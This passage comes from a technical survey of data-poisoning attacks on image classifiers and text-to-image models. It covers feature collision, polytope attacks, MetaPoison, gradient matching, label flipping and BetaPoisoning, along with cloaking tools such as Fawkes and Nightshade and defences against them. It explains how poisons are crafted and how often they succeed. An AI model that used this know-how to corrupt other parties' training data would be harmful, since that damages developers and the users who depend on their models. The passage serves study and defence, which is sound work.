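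The other condition is that the target lies inside the polytope in the victim's feature space. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, and a feature space has hundreds, so in a network the attacker did not optimise against, the target will practically never lie exactly inside. The attacker has to rely on a near miss. If r is the gap between the target's features and the nearest convex combination, the target's score is

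Σⱼ cⱼ s(φ(xⱼ)) + w·r,

and the attack succeeds as long as w·r does not cancel the first term. In the toy case, a victim's network that places the target at (0, 1, 0.8, 0) gives it +0.6 and the attack works, while one that places it at (0, 1, 0.4, 0) gives it −0.2 and the attack fails.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the polytope still improves the attacker's odds because the region within a given distance of a whole polytope is larger than the region within that distance of its nearest corner. This is a good reason to expect better transfer, but it does not guarantee that the attack will transfer to any particular victim.

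### Five poisons and eighteen surrogates

To craft the poisons, Zhu and colleagues alternate between finding the best weights for the current images and taking one gradient step on the images, then clipping the pixels. They also use dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at every step, so that each surrogate stands in for many slightly different networks without using more memory.

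In the main experiment, the attacker trained 18 surrogate networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, using six architectures with three dropout rates each. Each victim network had a new head trained on 500 other images, including five poisoned pictures of ships. Each attack targeted one of 50 frog images and could change each poison pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about 25 levels out of 255. Six of the eight victims shared an architecture with the surrogates but used different random seeds. The other two, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, had architectures outside the surrogate set.

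Convex Polytope succeeded in about half or more of its attacks against most victims, while feature collision using the same ensemble never succeeded in more than half against any victim.

These victims were only partly unknown to the attacker, because their extractors were trained on the same 48,000 images as the surrogates. *Bullseye Polytope* reports that the success rate fell to between 20 and 25 per cent when victims and surrogates were trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker who trains surrogates on downloaded public photographs is closer to this second case, though both halves still came from one tidy dataset with the same ten classes.

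When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, enclosing the target in a polytope of poisons in the last layer's feature space almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues therefore enclosed it in several layers at once, which raised the success rate above 60 per cent against victims with familiar architectures. The poisons still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates'.

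### Fixing the weights

Convex Polytope's objective reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so the target tends to end up near the edge, where a small shift in the victim's feature space can put it outside again. The poisons' weights also become uneven. *Bullseye Polytope* measures this with entropy, which is 2.32 bits when five poisons have equal weight. Under Convex Polytope, it settled at around 1.70 bits, equivalent to about three equally weighted poisons.

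Bullseye Polytope sets every weight to 1/k for k poisons and minimises

Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²,

which pulls the average of the poisons onto the target. To check that the even weights were responsible for the improvement, and not just the decision to fix them, the experiments included nine other sets of fixed weights. Sets closer to even generally did better, especially against unfamiliar architectures.

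Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation. Crafting five poisons against 18 surrogates with Convex Polytope took about 17 hours on a graphics card, and about 15 of those hours were spent finding the weights. Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes for the same number of steps.

Bullseye Polytope's largest gain came under full fine-tuning, where the attacker had 12 surrogate models of four architectures and ran each attack for 1,500 steps. The version that averages each poison's features over three random dropout draws had a success rate 26.75 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, averaged over eight victim models. It was also 12 times faster, taking 98 minutes instead of 1,180. Without the extra draws, the attack took 15 minutes and gained 18.25 points. With a frozen feature extractor, the version with three draws gained only about 7 points.

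Speed also lets the attacker use more poisons. In shorter runs against victims with frozen extractors, success rose from 28 per cent with three poisons to 42.5 per cent with five and 57.75 per cent with ten. Crafting ten poisons took seven minutes, compared with 603 minutes for Convex Polytope. When the limit on pixel changes was loosened from 0.01 to 0.05, success rose from 4.5 per cent to about 40 per cent, then levelled off at looser limits.

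In the car photograph test described earlier, averaging the features of five photographs raised the attack's success rate on unseen angles to 49.56 per cent against frozen extractors. The gain over a single photograph was somewhat smaller under full fine-tuning, at about 12 percentage points. The surrogates already classified all the cars reliably, so the cars were not unusually easy targets.

Most of this transfer disappears without an ensemble. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker has only one surrogate and a tighter pixel limit. When the surrogate was the victim's own extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent for Convex Polytope. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell to 10 per cent against a ResNet-18 with other weights, and to 6 to 9 per cent against other architectures. Each figure comes from only 100 trials,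 so a lead of one or two points over the older attacks could easily be chance. Centring the target works very well when the extractor is known, but the transfer seems to come mostly from having many surrogates trained on the right data.

### Cloaking faces

People who poison their own pictures to protect them face a harder version of the attacker's problem, because they do not know who will scrape the pictures, which network the scraper will use, or whether that network exists yet.

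*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) applies the feature collision idea to face recognition. Suppose Alice alters each of her photographs before posting it, so that its features move towards those of a very different-looking person. The software chooses that person from several people in a public dataset, picking the one whose average features are furthest from those of Alice's photographs. If a company scrapes the altered photographs and trains a model on them, the model learns to associate Alice's name with the wrong region of feature space. When a street camera takes an unaltered picture of her, its features fall outside that region, and the system matches it to whoever is nearest.

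Alice does not need to choose in advance which picture the system will get wrong, but the system must cover enough other people. In one test, it failed to recognise the user in 68 per cent of pictures when it covered only two people, and in more than 99 per cent when it covered more than six.

The alterations, called cloaks, worked perfectly when Alice and the company used the same extractor, but moved her features only slightly when the extractors differed. Shan and colleagues therefore crafted the cloaks on extractors that had undergone adversarial training, which is further training on slightly altered images so that small changes have less effect. A cloak that still moves the features of such an extractor has to use patterns that other extractors are likely to respond to as well. These cloaks protected users in at least 95 per cent of cases across four extractors.

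They then tried the cloaks on three commercial services, uploading 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author and testing on 32 uncloaked ones. Ordinary cloaks prevented every match on Microsoft Azure, 34 per cent of matches on Amazon Rekognition and none on Face++. Cloaks from the adversarially trained extractor prevented every match on all three.

Fawkes failed in a later test against Azure. Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, repeated the Azure test with a later version of the software, 0.3.1, and 70 cloaked photographs of one of the two researchers. Azure correctly identified all 31 test pictures at every cloaking strength, although the strongest cloaks lowered its average confidence from 96.6 to 79.3 per cent. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes team reported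 evidence in early 2021 that Azure had trained against their cloaks, and released a patch.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested the original release (version 0.3) and the update (version 1.0) on photographs of 530 celebrities. Version 0.3 substantially raised the error rate of only the extractor that the software used as its surrogate. Version 1.0 completely defeated its own newer surrogate and transferred to several older extractors, but it failed against MagFace and a version of CLIP adapted to faces.

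Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present this as evidence that cloaks fail once better models appear. The dates only partly support this claim, because MagFace came out in March 2021 and version 1.0 in April, so the update failed against a model that already existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues test the claim better in a separate experiment on ordinary photographs, which they altered to fool four networks from 2015 or earlier. A network from late 2015 classified 8 per cent of the altered images correctly, and one from 2020 classified 57 per cent correctly.

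Alice is also at a disadvantage because she moves first. Once a scraper has copied a photograph, she cannot change its cloak, but the company can wait for a better extractor and apply it to everything it has stored. Cloaking later photographs with stronger software does not solve this problem. When half of a user's pictures carried version 0.3 cloaks and half carried version 1.0 cloaks, the error rate on the extractor that version 1.0 targets was 6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when all of them carried version 1.0 cloaks.

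The company does not have to wait, because anyone can download Fawkes and cloak photographs whose clean versions they already have. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's developers, argued in University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that adversarial training would not help a company, because it could not tell which photographs had cloaks. A company that adds the cloaks itself does know. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked pictures of 265 people and trained an extractor to place each person's clean and cloaked pictures together. The system had failed to recognise cloaked users in 55 to 77 per cent of pictures before this training, but afterwards its error rate for them was no higher than for anyone else.

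### Poisoning a word

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacks text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to generate new ones from written prompts. It is meant for artists and companies who want to deter developers from training on their work without permission. It targets a concept such as "dog", so that the model draws something else when a user asks for a dog.

Suppose the owner wants prompts for dogs to produce cats. Nightshade takes a correctly captioned photograph of a dog and moves its features towards those of a cat, using the same kind of objective as feature collision and limiting how different the picture may look to a person. The target cat pictures come from an image generator given the prompt "a photo of a cat", so they are all very typical. The poisons all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary pictures of dogs vary a great deal and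 their effects partly cancel.

A dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures may contain few for any single concept. In one widely used set of 600 million, about 0.1 per cent have a caption that mentions a dog, and more than 92 per cent of concepts each appear with less than 0.04 per cent of the pictures. In the experiments, about 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough to make a model draw something else when prompted for a concept, while an attack using plainly mislabelled pictures needed 500 to 1,000. Poisoning "dog" also affected related words such as "puppy". When 250 concepts each had 100 poisoned pictures, one large model drew badly even for prompts that had not been attacked.

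With 200 poisons per concept, the attack succeeded 87 to 96 per cent of the time when the owner crafted them on the same model that the developer then trained, and 72 to 90 per cent when the two models differed. It transferred far better than the polytope attacks, but its task is also easier. The owner has 40 times as many poisons, does not have to target the features of one specific file, and succeeds if the model draws anything other than the right concept.

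The poisons transferred much less well to the alignment models that developers use to check whether a picture fits its caption. This helps the owner, because the checking model still classifies the picture as a dog. A filter of this kind caught only 47 per cent of the poisons, even when it was set to discard 10 per cent of the clean pictures.

The figure of 100 poisons comes mostly from pre-trained models that were being updated on 100,000 new pictures. For a model trained from scratch on a million pictures, the number of poisons needed grew in proportion to the clean data, at about 2 per cent of the pictures related to the concept. The pre-trained models had seen an average of 986,000 related pictures for each concept tested. If the same proportion held at that scale, poisoning one concept in a model trained from scratch would take about 20,000 pictures, which is plausible for a large film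 studio but not for one illustrator.

### Removing the poison

Like Fawkes, Nightshade is free to download, so developers can use it to build defences against it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) generates protected pictures with the public tools and trains a network to recognise what the tools add. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the network is an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct only the added pattern. If the entropy of that reconstruction exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern from it.

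LightShed flagged 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. A single trained network could also recognise the output of several tools, including Glaze, which protects an artist's style from imitation.

The removal step matters more to artists than the detection step. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it, because developers would then leave the protected pictures out of their training data, as the owners want. But a developer who can clean the pictures has no need to leave them out.

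Cleaning may not require examples from the protection tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), the developer uses an existing image generator, FLUX, to denoise protected pictures. An earlier method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then restores it with a standard upscaling model.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that protection tools could give each user a secret random component, so that a company could not learn to undo one person's cloaks by practising on another's. They describe designing such a tool as an open problem, and note that it would not protect users against a company that waits for a better model.

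## Why does feature collision weaken when the whole network is trained?

When the feature extractor is frozen, training can fit a poison only by moving the head's decision boundary, and the target then falls on the poison's side of the boundary too. If the victim trains every layer, gradient descent can also fit the poison by changing the extractor until the poison and the target no longer have the same features.

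Shafahi and colleagues observed this weakening in a small network modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, that had already been trained on CIFAR-10. They crafted one frog image whose features matched those of an airplane image, added it to the data and trained all the layers further. The two images overlapped in feature space before this training. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the head's decision boundary had hardly rotated. In InceptionV3, where the feature layers were frozen, one poison image had rotated the boundary by 23 degrees.

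Feature collision exploits the early layers' sensitivity to certain patterns of tiny pixel changes. Training on the poison with its correct label reduces that sensitivity, much as adversarial training is designed to do. More effective training by the victim therefore weakens the collision more.

One extra parameter in the toy case of dogs and fish is enough to show this. Let k measure how strongly the extractor responds to the attacker's pixel pattern, and let the poison's features be (1 − k, k, 0.9k). At k = 1 they are (0, 1, 0.9), the same collision as before. At k = 0 they are (1, 0, 0), an ordinary dog. The clean images and the target do not contain the pattern, so k makes no difference to them. Suppose the clean data hold the first two weights of the head at 1 and −1. The poison's score is then

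1 − 2k + 0.9k·w₃,

and training has to raise it from −1 to +1. At the start, with w₃ = 0, a small change in k moves the score more than twice as far as the same change in w₃, so gradient descent mostly changes k. With small steps of equal size for both parameters, it ends at k = 0 and w₃ = 0.24. The target's score rises only from −1 to −0.76, and the model still calls it a fish. With the extractor frozen, w₃ had to reach 2.22 and the target became a dog.

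### Fifty poisons and a faint picture of the target

Adding more poisons helps only if training cannot correct them all with the same change. In the toy case, 50 poisons that share one pattern also share one k, so they fail for the same reason as a single poison. Shafahi and colleagues saw the same failure in the real network when they made every poison from the same frog image. They therefore started each of 50 poisons from a different base image.

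They also laid a faint copy of the target over each base image before optimising it:

b ← 0.3t + 0.7b.

A pixel with brightness 100 in the frog and 200 in the airplane becomes 130. The extractor can learn to ignore an artificial pixel pattern without losing accuracy, but the overlay is made of the target's real features, which are harder to separate from the target. The overlay is also easier to see. A change of 30 levels is far above the 8-level limit used in later tests, and some of the frogs looked altered, though a reviewer who did not know the target might have missed it. For larger pictures, Shafahi and colleagues suggest hiding the target in the scene, for example by putting Bob into group photographs that carry Alice's name.

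With 50 poisons and the overlay, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60 per cent of 30 trials. Fewer poisons or a fainter overlay lowered the success rate. With airplanes as targets and frogs as the base class, the attack succeeded against 53 per cent of random targets and 70 per cent of the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly with the least confidence. In a test on one target, the attack failed when any one of the overlay, the varied bases or the feature collision step was left out.

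Even when the attack succeeded, the boundary moved by only fractions of a degree. Instead, as training pulled the poisons back towards the base class, it pulled the target's features along with them, because a network of this size could not find features that separated the target from 50 different poisons at once. This suggests that a larger network would resist the attack better.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The network classified only 74.5 per cent of clean test images correctly, whereas a ResNet-18 can reach about 95 per cent. It started from weights trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, and the victim then trained it for only ten epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of only 0.0000185. The extractor therefore had little chance to diverge from the one the attacker had used. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that an attacker in this position can alter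 the training data only for the last few epochs, which is an unusual kind of access.

A recreation of the attack with random pairs of classes and a similarly low learning rate succeeded in 92 of 100 trials. Against a ResNet-18, the success rate fell to 4 per cent. In the original network, it fell to 7 per cent when each pixel could change by at most 8 levels, and to 51 per cent when the network was trained with ordinary gradient descent, normalised inputs and randomly cropped and mirrored images, as is common practice.

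### Looking two steps ahead

Feature collision is even harder when the victim trains from scratch, because the victim's feature extractor does not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. The victim trains it from random weights, with the poisons in the data from the first step. The poisons therefore have to steer the training itself, which brings back the inner problem.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, approximated that problem by simulating only a short stretch of training. Let A(w) be the loss on the target when its label is the wrong class the attacker wants. MetaPoison takes two ordinary training steps on the clean data plus the poisons,

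w₁ = w₀ − η∇J(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − η∇J(w₁),

and then moves each poison x in the direction that lowers the target's loss after those steps:

x ← x − λ · ∂A(w₂)/∂x.

Back-gradient optimisation had unrolled 60 to 200 steps, and a full CIFAR-10 run in this experiment would have taken about 100,000. Two steps can be enough because most of the useful gradient comes from the first few, while numerical errors build up with each further step. Poisons fitted exactly to one training run also tend to fail in another, and the attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the training images.

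To make the poisons work at any point in an unknown training run, Huang and colleagues averaged the result over 24 surrogate networks, each at a different epoch. After each of 60 updates to the poisons, they gave new random weights to any surrogate that had reached the last epoch and trained the others for one more. This was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch, and it also worked on models trained by Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose training methods are hidden from users.

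MetaPoison took about six hours on one graphics card to craft 500 poisons for CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes for each poison, compared with the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues needed for feature collision. This comparison understates MetaPoison's computation, because every unrolled step also runs clean images through the network, which feature collision doesn't do. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put MetaPoison's total computation at roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. They trained their own victim models for 40 epochs, so an attacker would need about as much computation as training 220 of those models.

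### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* introduced gradient matching, which needs one surrogate and no simulated training steps. The method imitates the effect of adding the target to the training data with the wrong label, a crude attack that a human reviewer would stop. The mislabelled example would affect training only through its gradient, ∇A. If correctly labelled poisons produce a gradient in the same direction, the victim's network will learn the same mistake from them.

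Let g be the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce in the surrogate. The attacker minimises

1 − (∇A · g) / (‖∇A‖ ‖g‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Their lengths don't affect it, so if ∇A is (3, 4) and g is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 1 although g is only a fifth as long. Ignoring length is useful because gradients change greatly in size during training, and an attacker could not match their lengths throughout. In a test on ResNet-18, the cosine version succeeded in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 61 per cent for a version that matched both length and direction. In very narrow networks, the version that matched both did better.

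The attacker takes a trained network, picks training images from the base class and gives them small random changes. At each step, the attacker shifts, crops and sometimes mirrors the images as a victim's training program would, computes the cosine, and adjusts the pixels, keeping the changes within the limit. The attacker does this eight times, for 250 steps each, starting from new random changes each time, and keeps the poisons with the best alignment.

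Random shifts in the crafting process were important when the victim altered the images during training, as most people do. Without the shifts, those alterations cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 33 per cent. Adding the same kind of shifts to the crafting process raised it to 91 per cent.

For 500 poisons, 2,000 steps require a million image evaluations, equivalent to about 20 passes through CIFAR-10, though each step takes more computation than a normal training step because it differentiates a gradient. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics card. Gradient matching took less than four hours and used a public pre-trained network.

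They also put the other attacks' objectives into the same procedure and trained each victim from scratch. Poisons made up 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. Each figure below comes from ten targets, with eight victims per target.

| Objective | Six-layer network, up to 32 levels | ResNet-18, up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
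| MetaPoison (original code) | 35% | 43% |

Feature collision still worked about half the time in the shallow network trained from scratch, which fits the idea that a small network lacks the capacity to separate the target from the poisons that imitate it. The looser pixel limit must also have helped. The figures for MetaPoison may be a little low, because its settings were tuned for a tighter limit combined with a slight shift in colour.

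### How close it comes to the exact problem

Feature collision places the poison next to the target in a fixed network and never asks what training will do. Gradient matching asks what a single training step on the poisons would do to the target. For a small step size η,

A(w − ηg) ≈ A(w) − η ∇A · g.

The loss on the target falls most when ∇A · g is large, and the cosine is that product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Gradient matching is therefore close to a version of MetaPoison with one unrolled step and one surrogate. Because g includes the gradients for every layer's parameters, the objective also accounts for the changes in the early layers that undid the collision.

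Geiping and colleagues prove a stronger connection using the victim's whole training gradient, including clean images, in place of g in the formula above. If the cosine between this gradient and ∇A stays above some fixed positive value from some step onwards, and the steps are small enough, every step from then on lowers both A and the training loss. The victim ends up at a point where ∇A is zero, which is a local version of the exact attack's goal.

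The proof assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, which is the hardest part to achieve. The attacker aligns them only at the surrogate's parameters, and nothing guarantees that they stay aligned at the thousands of other parameter settings that the victim's training passes through. In one ResNet-18 that Geiping and colleagues followed, the average cosine between the gradients was positive in every epoch of training on the poisoned data. In clean training it was positive early on and then turned negative, as expected, because learning what airplanes look like should make the wrong label less likely. Even perfect alignment would not guarantee success, because the model need not give the wrong answer at a point of zero slope.

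Cinà and colleagues classify both MetaPoison and gradient matching as bilevel attacks. Gradient matching is still a heuristic in the wider sense, because it never follows a poison's effect through a training run. The backdoor attack Sleeper Agent later used the same gradient alignment to hide its trigger.

### ImageNet and the size of the budget

Gradient matching changed 0.05 per cent of the ImageNet pictures by up to 8 levels and succeeded against 80 per cent of newly trained ResNet-18 networks. That is about eight successes, because the experiment used ten targets with one victim each. The attack also worked in three of five runs in which the victim had dropped a random 70 per cent of the pictures, poisons included.

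A test on Cloud AutoML went less well, even with 0.1 per cent of the pictures poisoned and changes of up to 32 levels. The service trained five models, which the attacker wanted to label a picture of an otter as a Labrador. All five had "Labrador" among their top five answers, but only one ranked it first.

With a budget of 0.05 per cent of ImageNet, the attacker alters about half the pictures in the base class, because the dataset has 1,000 classes and all the poisons come from one of them. At 0.1 per cent the attacker alters practically the whole class. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked how much of a class one source might control by searching Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would hold 0.01 per cent of the dataset, a fifth of the 0.05 per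 cent budget.

### The common benchmark

Much of the early literature used different networks, pixel limits and classes to test each attack. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues tests every attack on the same randomly drawn targets and base images, with the same 8-level pixel limit. It includes the frozen-extractor tests described earlier and tests on victim networks trained from scratch with the usual crops and mirroring.

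On CIFAR-10, the attacker can alter 500 of the 50,000 images and crafts the poisons on a ResNet-18. The score is the average over 100 trials against each of a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11. On TinyImageNet, the attacker can alter 250 of the 100,000 images, and there are only 25 trials, all against a VGG16. In the frozen-extractor columns below, the attacker knows the extractor.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
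|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 1.3% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 0.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 2.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | 26% | not tested | 32% |

The success rate is 26 per cent here, against 90 per cent in *Witches' Brew*, partly because the pixel limit is halved and partly because the victim networks are unfamiliar. Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves and succeeded in 45 per cent of trials against ResNet-18, 36 per cent against MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent against VGG11. When they crafted the poisons on two networks of each design, success against VGG11 rose to 35 per cent and the average to 41 per cent.

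Cinà and colleagues write that feature collision is "totally ineffective" if training updates the extractor, but the TinyImageNet results contradict this. Bullseye Polytope, which aims for a collision with the average of several poisons, scores higher than gradient matching there, even though every layer of the victim models was trained from random weights. A difference in training setting therefore doesn't explain the contradiction.

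The survey's statement is too broad. The survey cites *Witches' Brew*, where the ResNet-18 results support the statement but the results for the six-layer network do not. Contrary to the statement, the polytope attacks also often succeeded under full fine-tuning, where the extractor changes but starts from weights close to the attacker's surrogates. *Bullseye Polytope* succeeded more often than Convex Polytope. Elsewhere in the survey, Cinà and colleagues say only that collision may not work properly when the whole model trains from scratch, which fits the evidence much better.

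Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching could easily be due to chance, since it is 11 successes against 8, each in 25 trials, with standard errors of nearly 10 percentage points. The gap between its 44 per cent success rate on TinyImageNet and 2.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be chance. One likely reason is that TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so 250 poisons equal half the base class, whereas the poisons on CIFAR-10 equal a tenth. The images are also larger and the victim network has a different design. The benchmark changed all of these together, so it cannot show which one mattered.

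### Averages hide easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues more recently tested how much the result depends on the target. They ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, trying to get each misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight ResNet-18 victims from scratch for each of the 900 attacks. Poisons made up 1 per cent of the training data. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but it varied widely between attacks. In 59 per cent of attacks, all eight victims predicted the attacker's chosen class, while in 17 per cent, fewer than 40 per cent of the victims did.

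How clean networks classify an image during training predicts much of this, as it did for feature collision. For some classes, the average success rate was as low as 47 per cent on the images that clean networks had classified correctly most consistently during training, compared with 94 per cent on those they had classified correctly least often. The attacker's choice of wrong class also made a large difference for the same image.

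One method predicts which wrong class is easiest to induce by using a trained clean model. For each wrong class, it computes the gradient for the target with that label and finds the smallest single step along the gradient that changes the model's prediction. A gradient matching attacker tries to make the victim's training take this step, so a target that needs only a short step should be easier to poison. The calculation requires neither the training data nor an actual attack.

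The networks tested, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, are convolutional designs from 2015 and 2014. Many current image models are instead transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and these success rates may not carry over to them. Even among convolutional networks, the same gradient matching poisons succeeded five times as often against ResNet-18 as against VGG11.

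## Why are linear models cheap to poison?

Feature collision and its successors target one chosen input, while indiscriminate attacks try to cause errors on many. Indiscriminate attacks are hard to mount against a deep network, because it can memorise a mislabelled example without changing much else. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so it can fit mislabelled examples deep inside the wrong class only by shifting or tilting that boundary, which changes its predictions for many other inputs. An attacker who knows roughly where the data lie can therefore do damage without simulating the victim's training.

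Linear models are still worth attacking. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, list malware detection and recommendation among the uses of linear models. The head that a victim trains on a frozen feature extractor is usually linear too.

### Flipping labels

The crudest attack changes some labels and leaves every input unchanged. *BadLabel* (2023) traces it to a 2010 attack on spam filters that labelled ordinary emails as "spam". Goldblum and colleagues point out that examples with flipped labels are not clean-label, but they contain no strange artefacts that might alert the victim. A reviewer can spot a flipped label only by comparing it with the content.

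A support vector machine is sensitive to such errors because of its loss function, the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y·s),

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and s is the classifier's score. An example on the boundary costs 1. A mislabelled example with a score of 9 on the wrong side costs 10, so training will trade away several borderline examples to reduce the cost of that one. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a finding by Zhang and Yang that linear support vector machines degrade significantly with only 5 per cent of labels flipped.

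An attacker can do better than flipping labels at random, but cannot try every set, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) proposes two shortcuts. One treats the labels as continuous numbers and adjusts them by gradient ascent on the test error. The other builds a set step by step, looking for flips whose effects reinforce each other. Both assume an attacker who knows the system and its training data perfectly, because the aim was to measure the worst possible damage. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 attack by Zhao and colleagues that also worked on linear models the attacker could not see.

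### Where to put a mislabelled point

An attacker who can add new examples can also choose where to place them. Suppose the data are one-dimensional, with the "−" class centred at −1 and the "+" class at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The victim has 50 training points from each class and uses a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the points of each class and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. On clean data the threshold is 0 and the classifier gets 15.9 per cent of new points wrong.

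The attacker adds 25 points labelled "+". If they all sit at −1, the centre of the "−" class, the average of the "+" points falls to

(50 × 1 + 25 × (−1)) / 75 = 0.33,

and the threshold moves to (−1 + 0.33) / 2 = −0.33. Putting the poisons further out has a larger effect.

| Position of the 25 poisons | Average of the "+" points | Threshold | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisons | 1 | 0 | 15.9% |
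| −1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 17.2% |
| −4 | −0.67 | −0.83 | 23.4% |
| Just short of −5 | Just above −1 | Just above −1 | 26.1% |
| −6 | −1.33 | −1.17, with the sides swapped | 70.9% |

At −5 the two averages are equal and the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. Beyond that point the "+" average lies to the left of the "−" average, so the classifier reverses its answers and does worse than random guessing.

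Placing the poisons in the densest part of the "−" class therefore raises the error by only 1.3 percentage points, when it could have risen by 10 or even 55, but it makes the poisons harder to find. Only about one genuine "−" point in 740 lies below −4, and practically no "+" points do, so a filter that discards extreme values would remove every poison there and almost no genuine points. The same filter can't remove poisons at −1 without discarding much of the "−" class. A filter that also considers labels has a better chance, because only one genuine "+" point in 44 lies that far to the left.

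### BetaPoisoning

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, turned dense placement into an attack on image classifiers, called BetaPoisoning. The attacker picks a class to invade, such as the digit 4, and a wrong label, such as "0". The attacker then looks for an image x at which the density of 4s is as high as possible, estimating it from n sample images x₁ to xₙ of that digit:

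P(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h).

Each sample adds a Gaussian bump centred on itself, so P is high where many bumps overlap. The constant h controls the width of the bumps, and the attack sets it to the average distance between two samples. With h = 10, a sample at a squared distance of 10 from x adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at a squared distance of 50 adds less than 0.01.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels to adjust. BetaPoisoning reduces this number by writing each poison as a mixture of k randomly drawn samples, called prototypes:

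x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ.

The attacker now adjusts only the coefficients β. Fifteen prototypes were enough for MNIST, and 30 worked best for CIFAR-10. The attacker starts with random coefficients between 0 and 1, updates them by gradient ascent on P, clips the pixels to their valid range and stops when P barely changes. No step involves training or querying a model. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data either, only similar images.

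The result looks much like an average 4. As in the polytope attacks, a linear classifier that puts every 4 on the correct side of its boundary must put their average there too. So it can fit an average 4 labeled "0" only by misclassifying some real 4s.

### How much time it saves

Cinà and colleagues compared BetaPoisoning with attacks that follow the gradient through training, including Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines. The times below are for the more strongly regularised of two victim models.

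| Task | Victim | Gradient through training | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 versus 0 | Support vector machine | 123 s | 11 s |
| MNIST, 4 versus 0 | Logistic regression | 261 s | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, frog versus ship | Support vector machine | 116 s | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, frog versus ship | Logistic regression | 16,851 s | 9 s |

In the last row, one time is nearly five hours and the other is nine seconds. Logistic regression has no small set of support vectors to work with, so its Hessian probably explains the 64-fold increase in time from MNIST to CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3.9 times as many numbers as an MNIST image, and 3.9 cubed is about 60, which is close to the measured increase.

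BetaPoisoning lowered accuracy about as much as the slower attacks, and sometimes more. It also worked against classifiers that distinguish three digits, which the older support vector machine attack cannot target.

These experiments are very small, though. The victims had 400 clean training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10, and the timed attacks added 100 and 75 poisons, so poisons made up a fifth of the training data. Few attackers control that much of someone else's data. At this scale the exact attack on a support vector machine was already practical, since an attacker can easily wait two minutes instead of 11 seconds.

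It is also odd that the two kinds of attack did similar damage, since the one-dimensional case suggests that dense placement should do much less. One likely reason is that a pixel cannot go beyond black or white, so the exact attack cannot move a poison to an extreme value like −4. Gradient ascent can also get stuck at a mediocre poison. Either way, the result is weaker evidence about dense placement in general than about images.

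### Regularisation

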